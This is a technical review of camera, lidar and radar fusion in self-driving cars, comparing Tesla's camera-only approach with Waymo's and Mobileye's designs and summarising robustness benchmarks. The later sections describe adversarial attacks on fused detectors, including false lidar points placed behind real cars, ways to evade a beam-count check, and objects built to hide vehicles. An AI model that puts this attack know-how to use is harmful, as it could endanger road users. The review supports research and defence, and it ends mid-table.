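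The voting example supports part of this argument: a sensor that is often wrong can make detection worse if the software combines the results crudely. Adding the weaker sensor to the lidar quadrupled false alarms under one rule and more than tripled misses under the other. But removing a sensor doesn't settle which one was right. When a camera misses a pedestrian whom a lidar would have detected, a car without lidar has no conflicting result to warn it of the error.

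Tesla's other argument is that people drive with their eyes, so cameras must provide enough information. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem, according to Crypto News Navigator. Cost is another argument for using only cameras. Asterisk points out that serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of vehicles, so a cheaper car could spread much faster. If camera-only cars were safer than human drivers, even if less safe than cars with lidar, their faster spread could prevent crashes.

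Tesla's driving record doesn't yet show that cameras alone are safe enough. By August 2026 its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). That is too few miles to measure the rate of serious crashes. Electrek also puts the robotaxis' crash rate with safety monitors on board at about three times that of human drivers, though robotaxi operators report minor bumps that human drivers often don't.

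When Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m. in October 2026, Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as grey kittens on grey asphalt, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness wouldn't hide the kitten, but distance might. The example lidar from earlier sections would record about six points on a kitten 20 m away and one at 50 m.

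### The case for combining lidar, radar and cameras

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras may be enough to match human drivers or to assist them. But he argues, according to Electrek, that a car meant to be far safer than people needs better sensing, because safety gains level off too early with weak sensors. He showed an example from a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was nearly blank but the lidar clearly recorded a pedestrian at the roadside.

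Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, makes a similar case for radar. It measures relative speed directly and keeps working in dense fog, dust and glare, and he sees no technical justification for dropping it (Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*).

Waymo's record is much longer than Tesla's. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. This shows that disagreements between sensors do not prevent a car from driving safely, but it can't show how much of the safety comes from lidar and radar, because Waymo's software, maps, routes and operations also differ from Tesla's. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that the lack of comparable safety metrics rules out a statistical comparison with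 other companies' systems. A fair test would compare the same car and software with and without lidar.

Dolgov also said that the sensors are not backups for one another. Each has its own encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, and Waymo merges the encoders' outputs into a single picture of the surroundings. This is feature-level fusion, which has advantages in accuracy but can hide failures.

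### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors feeding one model of the surroundings complement each other but provide no real backup, because the model relies on all of them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of mud on the front camera, and doubts that a system designed to need every sensor could keep driving safely.

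Mobileye therefore builds two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each must be able to detect everything and drive the car by itself, and the company developed them on separate test fleets. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive at the time, compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

When the three sensors' subsystems disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, the majority can decide. For outputs with no natural majority, such as a lane's position, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose three roles. A primary system predicts the lane, a guardian checks the prediction, and a fallback supplies its own if the guardian rejects the first. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is again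 3ε² − 2ε³.

The design could also make testing feasible. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, calculates that directly demonstrating the required safety would take more than a billion hours of driving, the amount 3.3 million cars drive in a year. If two subsystems fail independently, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and both will fail together only once in a billion hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* therefore puts the validation data needed at tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions. Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, which adds a margin for statistical confidence, requires about 117,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem, still far below the three billion needed for a direct test.

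All of this depends on the subsystems failing nearly independently. The 2017 paper allows joint failures to be c times as frequent as independence would predict. In the nuScenes data above, c is about 1.5, which would hardly matter, but those detectors failed very often, and c can be far larger when failures are rare. If a shared cause makes both subsystems fail once in a million hours, c is 1,000, and the car fails a thousand times as often as intended. Ruling out such a cause by driving would take millions of hours. Demonstrating the full target would take billions, and Mobileye wanted to avoid that test.

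The paper therefore argues for making errors independent by using sensors that work in different ways. Radar copes with bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while the opposite is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper expects cameras to miss objects and lidar to report ghost objects. In fog measurements by Ikeda and colleagues, however, the lidar lost two thirds of its true echoes from vehicles, so it is likely to miss objects too. Radar in the second subsystem could still find the cars, but it is much less likely to find a pedestrian, because radar networks detect pedestrians poorly.

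The subsystems also share the software that chooses between them. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, argued in an article carried by MacSurfer that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail, and that the extra code needs its own testing.

Shashua has also said that a car with low-level fusion would have to stop driving at once if a sensor failed, whereas Mobileye's could continue. But Dolgov described a Waymo that caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and still drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors. Mobileye has no comparable driverless record. In July 2026 Shashua told reporters that the company was "very close to taking out the driver" and expected a first commercial launch in Florida with Volkswagen by the end of the year (Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*).

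## Fused detection when one sensor is degraded, misaligned or lost

Researchers usually test how well a fused detector works with a bad sensor by corrupting that sensor's data in ordinary recordings, using software, and leaving the other sensors' data intact. Most of these tests use the nuScenes dataset.

### Lidar loss in the 2023 benchmarks

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, simulated seven faults based on real driving data, including mud on a camera lens and a frozen lidar frame. When they removed every lidar point, all three fusion networks they tested this way scored zero, although the cameras still worked. Losing cameras lowered the best networks' scores much less. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 with all six cameras to 64.4 with only the front one.

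One of the faults was based on a rainy day when a black car returned almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it looked normal. Yu and colleagues simulated this by giving each object a 50% chance of losing all its points. TransFusion's score fell to 34.6, about the score expected if it detected none of the objects without points. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, also lost half its score. The cameras had a clear view of these objects but evidently helped TransFusion detect very few of them.

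*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 lidar, camera and fused detectors under 27 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. On nuScenes, the lidar and fused detectors lost less than 20% of their scores on average, while the camera detectors lost more than 40%. The fused detector BEVFusion had the highest average score under corruption, 61.0, down from 68.5 on clean data.

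This advantage was less reliable when a corruption affected both sensors. In simulated snow on KITTI, the car detection score of the fused detector Focals Conv fell from 85.9 to 34.8, while that of the lidar detector SECOND fell from 81.6 to 52.3. On nuScenes, BEVFusion still beat the lidar detectors in snow. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes handle bad weather better because the dataset includes rainy scenes.

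The fused detectors also had different weaknesses, because relying more on one sensor protected a network from faults in the other. Noisy images lowered FUTR3D's score by 12.9% and TransFusion's by 2.5%. But when the software made errors in correcting the point cloud for the car's own movement, FUTR3D scored 31.9, while TransFusion scored 9.0, less than CenterPoint did using only lidar.

### Blurred cameras and missing radar points

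Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar networks on nuScenes. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and a radar version of DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. The team applied eight distortions to the images, some of which imitate a dirty lens or a vibrating camera, and altered the radar points in three ways. They distorted images from only the front camera, one of six.

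The table gives the mAP of the two object detectors.

| Test | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tests, unaltered data | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Mild vertical blur, front camera | 0.290 | 0.407 |
| Medium vertical blur, front camera | 0.272 | 0.361 |
| Strong vertical blur, front camera | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Radar tests, unaltered data | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
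| 50% more radar points, all false | 0.372 | 0.537 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |

CRN's two starting scores differ so much that the camera and radar tests probably used different versions of the network. The higher score, 0.575, matches the one its developers published for a large version. The relative losses are still informative. Strong blur in one camera lowered CRN's score by 25%, while losing 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%. That 3% is close to the noise, since adding 10% false radar points slightly raised both detectors' scores.

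The distance-estimating networks showed a similar imbalance. Strong vertical blur raised Cam&mmWave's average error from 2.0 to 10.4 m and DORN's from 2.4 to 10.3 m. Removing 70% of the radar points raised the error of all three networks by at most about 4%.

### Robust to radar failure, or barely using radar?

CRN's small loss may mean that the network copes well with a failing radar, or that it barely uses radar, in which case radar would be of little help when a camera fails. Zhou and colleagues never removed all the radar points, so their results can't show which explanation is right. *CRN* (2023) reports average precision for cars with all the radar points removed.

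| Network | Working sensors | Average precision, cars |
|---|---|---|
| CRN | Cameras and radar | 68.8 |
| CRN | Cameras (radar off) | 43.8 |
| BEVDepth, a camera detector | Cameras | 49.4 |
| CRN | Radar (cameras off) | 12.8 |
| CenterPoint, trained on radar | Radar | 30.6 |

CRN clearly uses radar, because it scores 19 points more than the camera detector. But it isn't robust to losing radar completely, because it then scores less than a detector that never had radar. Without cameras, CRN gets less than half the score of a simple radar detector. It uses radar partly to place image features at the correct distance, which doesn't help when there are no image features to place.

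Removing 70% of the radar points does little harm, probably because it rarely removes all the points on an object. If a car has ten points across the several radar sweeps that CRN combines, and each has a 70% chance of being removed, the chance of losing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. CRN was also trained on data with radar points randomly removed, as in this test. A broken radar, by contrast, leaves a whole direction empty. With the radar switched off in half of the views around the vehicle, CRN's score for cars fell by 11.8 points.

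The blur results also suggest that radar can't replace a camera. At their strongest settings, all eight distortions reduced the scores of CRN and RADIANT by 21% to 26%. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the camera-only network DETR3D lost 26% of its score when the front camera was missing. Badly blurring the front camera's images lowered the scores of the two networks with radar about as much as removing the camera lowered the score of the one without. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but radar seems to have helped the networks detect very few of the objects ahead that the blurred camera missed.

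Radar is more useful when the camera images are poor but still contain some information. On the night-time scenes in nuScenes, CRN scored 30.4 and the camera detector scored 16.8.

*RCBEVDet++* (2024) reports that a later network, RCBEVDet, lost 10.4 points for cars when all the radar data was missing, compared with 25.0 for CRN. RCBEVDet had been trained with sensors randomly removed. Its smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean its design is better, because a network that gained less from radar would also lose less without it.

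### Misaligned sensors

Fusion software needs the sensors' exact positions relative to one another, which heat, vibration and bumps can gradually change. Dong and colleagues note that the makers of one driving dataset had to recalibrate their sensors almost every day.

If a camera turns by an angle θ and its calibration isn't updated, a point at distance R appears R tan θ to one side of its true position. A one-degree turn shifts a point by 17 cm at 10 m and by 87 cm, about half the width of a car, at 50 m. The software may then combine a distant car's lidar points with an image of the road beside it.

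Measured losses from misalignment range from almost nothing to more than half the score. When Dong and colleagues simulated misalignment on KITTI, the fused detector Focals Conv's score for cars fell from 85.9 to 43.0, and EPNet's, another fused detector, fell from 82.7 to 35.1. On nuScenes, their simulated misalignment reduced BEVFusion's score only from 68.45 to 68.39. Losses also differed between detectors within nuScenes when Yu and colleagues turned each camera by 1 to 5 degrees. MVX-Net's score fell from 61.0 to 50.8 and BEVFusion's from 67.9 to 67.4.

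The stage at which a network merges the data probably explains much of this. Focals Conv, EPNet and MVX-Net attach image features to the lidar data early, so features from the wrong part of the image contaminate the lidar features. BEVFusion processes each sensor separately and merges the results on a ground grid, where the lidar features remain intact. Lidar detectors alone also score about 65 on nuScenes, so BEVFusion would lose only about three points if it ignored the misplaced images. Scoring rules matter too, because KITTI is stricter than nuScenes about misplaced boxes.

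Misplaced radar points can also cause errors. *RCBEVDet++* reports that shifting each point at random by up to a metre in each horizontal direction lowered CRN's mAP by 5.1 points and RCBEVDet's by 1.5. RCBEVDet has a component that learns to match radar and image features that are slightly misaligned.

The other remedy is to recalibrate the sensors automatically while the car is in use. *RLCNet* (2025) aligns lidar, radar and cameras with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 degrees, which shifts a point 50 m away by about 20 cm. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) used a network to recalibrate the radar and camera from random wrong starting positions, after which CRN's mAP was only 0.27% lower than with the correct calibration.

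But automatic correction can also increase misalignment. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested a correction method on recordings from the Argoverse 2 dataset. Starting from a mild error of 1.25 degrees, the method increased the average error to 6.2 or 8.1 degrees, depending on which lidar points it used. At 50 m, that is an increase from 1.1 m to at least 5.5 m. Starting from 7.5 degrees, the method left the error almost unchanged with one choice of points and increased it to 9.1 degrees with the other.

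### Delayed data

Sensors record at different rates, so fusion software pairs each image with the point cloud whose timestamp is closest. If the lidar data is 50 ms older than the software assumes, a car closing at 20 m/s appears 1 m farther away than it is. The error also affects parked cars, because the self-driving car has moved since the lidar scan.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measures how such delays affect detection. It studies deliberate interference, but a fault in the car's network could cause the same delays. The table gives average precision for detecting cars when the data is one frame old.

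| Delayed sensor | MVX-Net, KITTI | BEVFusion, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| Lidar | 9.7 | 30.5 |

The collapse in MVX-Net's score makes its detections look worse than they are. KITTI's lidar records ten frames per second, so a car driving at 10 m/s moves 1 m between frames. A box 4.5 m long that is 1 m too far forward or back has an IoU of at most 0.64 with the true box, below the 0.7 that KITTI requires. The network can therefore find every car and still score close to zero. A planner could still use many of these boxes, although a metre's error matters when a car is about to brake or merge.

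When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion scored 9.6, so the up-to-date images must have been correcting some of the lidar's errors when only the lidar was late. Dong and colleagues found a smaller loss on nuScenes when they delayed one sensor's data by a frame. BEVFusion's score across all object classes fell from 68.5 to 49.0.

In tracking, the camera's timing mattered more. Shahriar and colleagues tested a network that detects and tracks cars in one step, and a three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%. This measure counts missed cars, false detections and cases where the network confuses one car with another. Delaying both the camera and lidar by five frames lowered tracking accuracy by only 1.4%. The mismatch between the sensors caused most of the drop in this test, but on a road, equally old data from both sensors would still be dangerous.

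Researchers have also designed networks specifically for delayed lidar. *Timealign* (2024) uses earlier frames to predict the current lidar features. With lidar one frame late, it did better than GraphBEV, a network designed for misaligned sensors, but slightly worse when the timing was correct.

### Training with missing sensors

A network trained without empty point clouds may produce nonsense when it gets one. The simplest remedy is to remove a sensor's data at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15%. Its network kept 85% of its mAP when all the cameras failed and 67% when the lidar failed.

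*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving its network, MoME, three separate decoders, the parts that turn features into boxes. One uses only lidar features, another only camera features, and the third uses both. A small component called a router selects one of the three for each candidate object, based on the features around it. The team first trained the decoders on complete data, then trained the router with the lidar missing a third of the time and the cameras missing another third.

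The table compares MoME with a standard version of BEVFusion and with CMT, which has a single decoder and was also trained with missing sensors. All scores are mAP on nuScenes.

| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No lidar | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| No cameras | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Lidar covers only the front 120° | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 46.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
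| Half of objects have no lidar points | 63.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| Mud on camera lenses | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

Without lidar, CMT had already made most of the improvement over BEVFusion, scoring 38.3. MoME, which uses separate decoders, added 4.2 points. CMT's training may not explain its whole lead over BEVFusion, because the two models also differ in design.

When the lidar covered only a third of the surroundings, BEVFusion kept about a third of its score, so it found almost nothing elsewhere. It lost only five points when half of the objects had no lidar points but their surroundings still did. It can evidently recognize objects from images, but only where the rest of the lidar data looks normal. The version of BEVFusion that Yu and colleagues tested did much worse when object points were missing, scoring 39.2, so results for one network don't necessarily apply to another of the same name.

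MoME's extra decoders did not reduce measured accuracy on clean data and added only 4 ms of processing time per frame, but the total was still 274 ms, or fewer than four frames per second on the researchers' hardware. The router was essential. When the researchers removed it and kept the output with the highest confidence score, mAP on clean data fell to 33.4, because the decoders' scores weren't comparable.

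### Failures outside the training

MoME's advantage over CMT nearly disappeared when a sensor was degraded but still working. It led by 0.1 points with four lidar beams, 0.3 with missing object points and 0.6 with mud on the lenses. This is probably because the correct choice for the router during training was the combined decoder unless a whole sensor was missing, so it never had to learn when to reject poor data. In simulated fog it still sent 99% of candidate objects to the combined decoder, and it did the same in real night-time scenes. MoME scored 67.9 in the fog and CMT 66.3, but the router can't have contributed much to that lead.

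*SARFusion* similarly criticizes earlier methods for preparing mostly for faults chosen in advance. It also chooses between camera, lidar and combined branches for each object, but bases the choice partly on an estimate of how reliable each sensor is across the whole scene.

Other researchers add a repair module to an existing detector. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) replaces the fusion step with one that can handle a missing or corrupted sensor. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the features after fusion and leaves the original detector in place. This module improved results by 4.4% in low light but by only 1.2% when cameras failed. A repair made after fusion can't recover objects that are missing from the fused features.

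### Weighting sensors by availability

A network with three sensors still has two if one fails. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, combined camera, lidar and radar data from K-Radar, the dataset with real fog and snow. Their network divides the ground into small patches, converts each sensor's features for a patch into a common format, and calculates how much weight to give each sensor there. During training, it had to detect objects with each of the seven possible combinations of sensors.

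The table gives its average precision for cars, using the same trained network throughout.

| Working sensors | All weather | Normal | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 57.2 |
| All three, lidar damaged | 58.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 |
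| Radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |

Radar added only half a point to camera and lidar in normal weather, but almost nine points in heavy snow. Testing only in good weather would have made radar look almost useless. The camera added little in either condition. Paek and Kong consider their camera network a weakness, and they trained it only on scenes in normal or overcast weather.

Training the network on all seven combinations of sensors, to prepare it for missing ones, did not reduce its accuracy when all three worked. The score for cars rose from 77.5 to 79.3, and the score for buses and trucks rose from 60.2 to 60.4. With three sensors, the network processed 13.5 frames per second on a single graphics card.

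Damaged lidar was still a serious problem, lowering the network's score by 20 points in normal weather. The remaining lidar data did help, since removing lidar entirely lowered the score by another 10 points. A damaged camera lowered the score by less than two points across all weather, about the same as having no camera.

Neither MoME's tests nor these included delayed data, which might be harder for both networks to handle because they choose or weight sensors by the features each sensor produces. A point cloud that is 100 ms old has as many points as a new one and shows every car as clearly, so its features might not reveal the delay.

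## Deliberate attacks on fused detection

An attacker can choose which sensor to disturb and how, whereas mud on a lens or a loose camera mount disturbs a sensor at random. Researchers often describe fusion as a defence because an attacker would have to deceive the camera and the radar as well as the lidar.

If each sensor has its own detector, this argument never fully holds for both kinds of error at once. The table shows how many of three sensors an attacker must fool under each rule for combining the detectors' outputs.

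| Rule | To hide a real object | To create a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sensor's report | All three | One |
| Require all three to agree | One | All three |
| Follow the majority | Two | Two |

A majority vote helps only against weak attacks. If an attack deceives each sensor 20% of the time, independently of the others, the voting formula given earlier puts its success rate against the majority at about 10%. If it deceives each sensor 80% of the time, its success rate against the majority is about 90%, so the attacker does better against the vote than against a single sensor.

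Feature-level networks follow no explicit rule, so researchers have to measure how well they resist.

### Evidence that fusion helps

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang et al., 2022) compared four versions of the image detector YOLOv4. One used only camera images, one used only lidar data converted into an image of distances, and two used both. One of the fused versions merged the data at its input, and the other processed each sensor's data separately and then merged the features. On unaltered Waymo frames, the fused versions had an mAP of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera version and 0.238 for the lidar version.

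The team then ran white-box attacks that slightly changed the pixels or shifted the lidar points. When they attacked one sensor, the fused versions generally kept higher scores than the version that used only that sensor. The network that merged the data at its input resisted changes to the whole image best. In black-box tests, the team designed the changes on one network and applied them to another. Altered images did less damage in these tests than in the white-box ones, and altered lidar data did little damage in either.

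However, the test was lenient towards lidar errors. The networks drew boxes in the image, so a car at the wrong distance could still count as correct. Converting the lidar points into an image also smoothed out some of the shifts. AVOD, an older fusion network that uses a top-down view of the lidar data, was very vulnerable to attacks on either sensor. On KITTI, altering the lidar data barely affected the network that merged the data at its input, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this network made little use of lidar anyway.

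They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked data with correct labels to the training set, but it often made the fused networks worse. After training on altered images, the network that merged the data at its input scored 0.200 on clean data instead of 0.361. It also became more vulnerable to lidar attacks and to all but the strongest image attacks. One network trained this way drew a box far larger than the car inside it. Training on altered lidar data did improve resistance to attacks on the whole point cloud. Confining the training attacks to the area of the cars did less harm, and attacking both sensors during training brought only a small benefit.

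Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested a more practical attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) and found that fusion protected better against it. They simulated adding false lidar points copied from partly hidden cars. Sun and colleagues had used this black-box method on lidar detectors and created phantoms in over 80% of frames. Against three of four camera-lidar networks, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were already false on unaltered data.

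### Altering only the camera image

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar networks with printable patterns, without changing the lidar data. They optimized the patterns with full knowledge of each network. They designed some to go on the road and hide everything nearby, and others to go on a single object and hide only that object. The table gives the results on nuScenes recordings, with a camera-only network for comparison.

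| Network | mAP, before and after a pattern on the road | Object's confidence score, before and after a pattern on it |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
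| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

Patterns on the object worked against every network. The object's confidence score fell by 79% on average in the fused networks and by 90% in the camera-only one, so the intact lidar data gave little protection. Whether a network still detects the object depends on the confidence threshold. The fused networks' average score after the attack was 0.156, which is above a threshold of 0.1 but below one of 0.3.

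Of the six networks, patterns on the road affected only the two called BEVFusion, the only two that merge the sensors' data on a ground grid. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) explains that BEVFusion spreads image features through 3D space according to an estimated depth map. Altered features from the road can therefore end up in grid cells near real objects. TransFusion uses the image only to refine lidar proposals, and there are no proposals on an altered patch of empty road.

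BEVFusion tolerates accidental camera faults well. In the tests by Park and colleagues, a version of it lost only 14% of its mAP when every camera failed. The two versions attacked with road patterns lost 57% and 38%, so a deceptive image can do more damage than no image. The comparison is rough, because Cheng and colleagues designed each road pattern for one scene in which the self-driving car was standing still.

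Their physical test was also limited, because no lidar scanned the staged scene. They photographed volunteers in positions matching those of pedestrians in 30 nuScenes frames, then substituted these photographs for the front camera's images and kept the original lidar data. The pattern lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217, which shows that a printed pattern still works when photographed.

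Tu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, had already identified the camera as the weak point. They added an object to a vehicle in both the images and the lidar data, and a single design hid various vehicles from fused detectors. The altered image features caused most of the failures. The object could also cause false detections far from the vehicle, because a network that projects image features into 3D can place altered features at distances where there is nothing. Tu and colleagues improved resistance significantly by combining adversarial training with a step that removes noise from the features, which worked better than adversarial training alone had for Wang and colleagues.

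Lidar can also be the weak point of a fused detector. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024) hid a car from a fused detector by adding a limited number of lidar points, without changing the camera image. LoGoNet, the camera-lidar network in *ATLAS*, missed every vehicle whose lidar points had all been removed.

### False lidar points in line with a real car

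Most fused networks rejected copied lidar points because the image showed empty road where the false cars stood. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore tested false points where the image did show a car. They call this the frustum attack.

The attack exploits the camera's imprecise estimates of distance. The edges of a car's box in the image, extended out into space, enclose a widening pyramid called a frustum, and any lidar point inside it falls within the box, whatever its distance. In one simulated example, a real car was 25 m ahead and the false points were about 7 m behind it. The camera detected a car in that direction and the lidar had points there, so the data from the two sensors seemed consistent. The detector placed the car at the false points, although there were only 20 of them, compared with 238 on the real car.

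That detector assigns one 3D box to each box in the image, so creating the phantom also made the real car disappear. A self-driving car that planned to stop just behind the phantom would hit the real car. The car's size in the image could reveal the false distance, because a car at 32 m should look about a fifth smaller than the same car at 25 m, but software that compares only directions doesn't check size. Radar would have measured the true distance independently, but none of the eight perception systems in the study used it.

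Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million cases on KITTI, using three lidar detectors and four fused ones. For nearly every car 15 to 40 m away, at least one choice of the number and distance of false points produced a phantom. At 35 m, about half of the real cars could be hidden from every network except EPNet. Both results count a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations worked, so they are not the success rates of an attacker on the road, who could not try them all. But the attack needed no knowledge of the networks, and the average minimum number of false points required was generally below 20.

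The attack also evades a check proposed by Sun and colleagues, which looks for lidar beams that pass through a detected car. A real car 6 m away stops about 2,000 beams, so a phantom made of 60 points is easy to spot because far too many beams pass through it. At 30 m a real car stops only about 80 beams, so 60 false points look almost normal. When Hallyburton and colleagues injected false cars at that distance, the check hardly reduced the attack's success rate. A phantom behind a real car is even harder to catch, because the real car stops most of the beams first. Hallyburton and colleagues also made the check reject a real car 50 m away more than 40% of the time by adding false points behind it.

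The physical evidence comes from the older VLP-16 lidar. The team kept false points at chosen distances behind a car, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the signal source and the target moving. Random clusters of false points worked about as well as car-shaped ones, so the attack might still work on some newer lidars that vary their pulse timing, which scatters the false points. A scatter of tens of metres would probably defeat the attack, but a scatter of about a metre, which Sato and colleagues measured on one such lidar, might not.

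### One object that deceives several sensors

An object's shape affects both its image and its point cloud, so a single object can cause both camera and lidar detection to fail. In 2021, researchers 3D-printed an object designed to go undetected by both sensors. Their white-box attack, MSF-ADV, succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fusion software in open-source driving systems. In simulation, a car running one of these systems hit the object every time. The object also went undetected by fusion algorithms other than the one it was designed for.

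Radar can defeat an attack of this kind. In a 2024 study of fusion, Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier roof-mounted object in 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar. The camera detected the vehicle in 1% of cases and the lidar in 51%, but the radar detected it every time. Their fusion rule accepted a detection from any sensor, so the attack never succeeded. This is some of the clearest evidence that an extra sensor protects a car, although the same rule would also accept every phantom object the radar produced.

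Zhu and colleagues then designed objects to affect all three sensors. To test the objects, they drove a Lincoln MKZ towards a parked sedan, from 30 m away to 5 m, at two locations. The table gives the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the sedan.

| Test | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the objects (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | Not reported |
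| With the objects (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

The lidar and camera each still detected the sedan in a few frames, but rarely in the same ones. Accepting a detection from either sensor therefore raised the detection rate, but only to 10% of frames. At least one sensor detected the sedan in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 m, but none did beyond 15 m. Results were similar at 5 and 20 mph.

Passive objects can deceive conventional radar software as well as neural networks like the one TileMask deceived. In this attack, the objects weakened the sedan's echo until it fell below the CFAR threshold.

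The conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the detection software, chose the two locations and designed the objects for those locations in advance. The camera and lidar detectors, YOLOv3 and PointPillars, both date from 2018. The recordings began at a distance of 30 m, so they don't show whether the sedan would have stayed hidden at highway braking distances.

In simulation, the same method lowered the detection rate of six other fusion systems from 100% to between 0% and 10%. As a defense, the team identified places around 6,851 vehicles where added objects harmed detection most, then retrained the network with a penalty for depending on those places. Retraining reduced the attack's success rate against the decision-level system from 94% to about 50%.

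### Which sensor each system depends on

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each sensor contributes to a fused result. They varied one object property at a time, choosing properties that mainly affect a single sensor, and recorded the largest change in the fused confidence score for each sensor. They then scaled these changes so that the sensors' shares in each system add up to 1.

| System | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
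|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | Not used |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | Not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | 0.90 | Not used | 0.10 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | Not used | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The decision-level system depended on its three sensors about equally, while every other system relied mainly on one. RRPN, a cascade that starts with radar, depended most heavily on a single sensor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that decision-level fusion is more robust, because deceiving one or two sensors may not be enough to fool the system.

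That conclusion is plausible but rests on a single decision-level system. The lidar shares may also be too high, since the property the team varied to affect lidar also strongly affected the camera and radar. Attacking a sensor with a low share can still badly degrade detection. The camera accounts for only 0.19 of BEVFusion's result here, yet Cheng and colleagues cut the mAP of two versions of BEVFusion by more than a third by altering only the camera image.

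### Tests on newer networks

Many current networks combine several lidar sweeps or use information from earlier camera frames. If an attack alters only the newest data, the older data can still reveal the object. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a self-driving car approaching a stationary traffic cone, with matching camera images and lidar points for each moment, then optimized the cone's colours and shape against three networks.

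For each network, the table gives the share of cones whose detection score fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3 after the attack. The last column shows results for the team's adaptation of MSF-ADV, which changes only the shape.

| Network | Colours changed | Shape changed | Both changed | MSF-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
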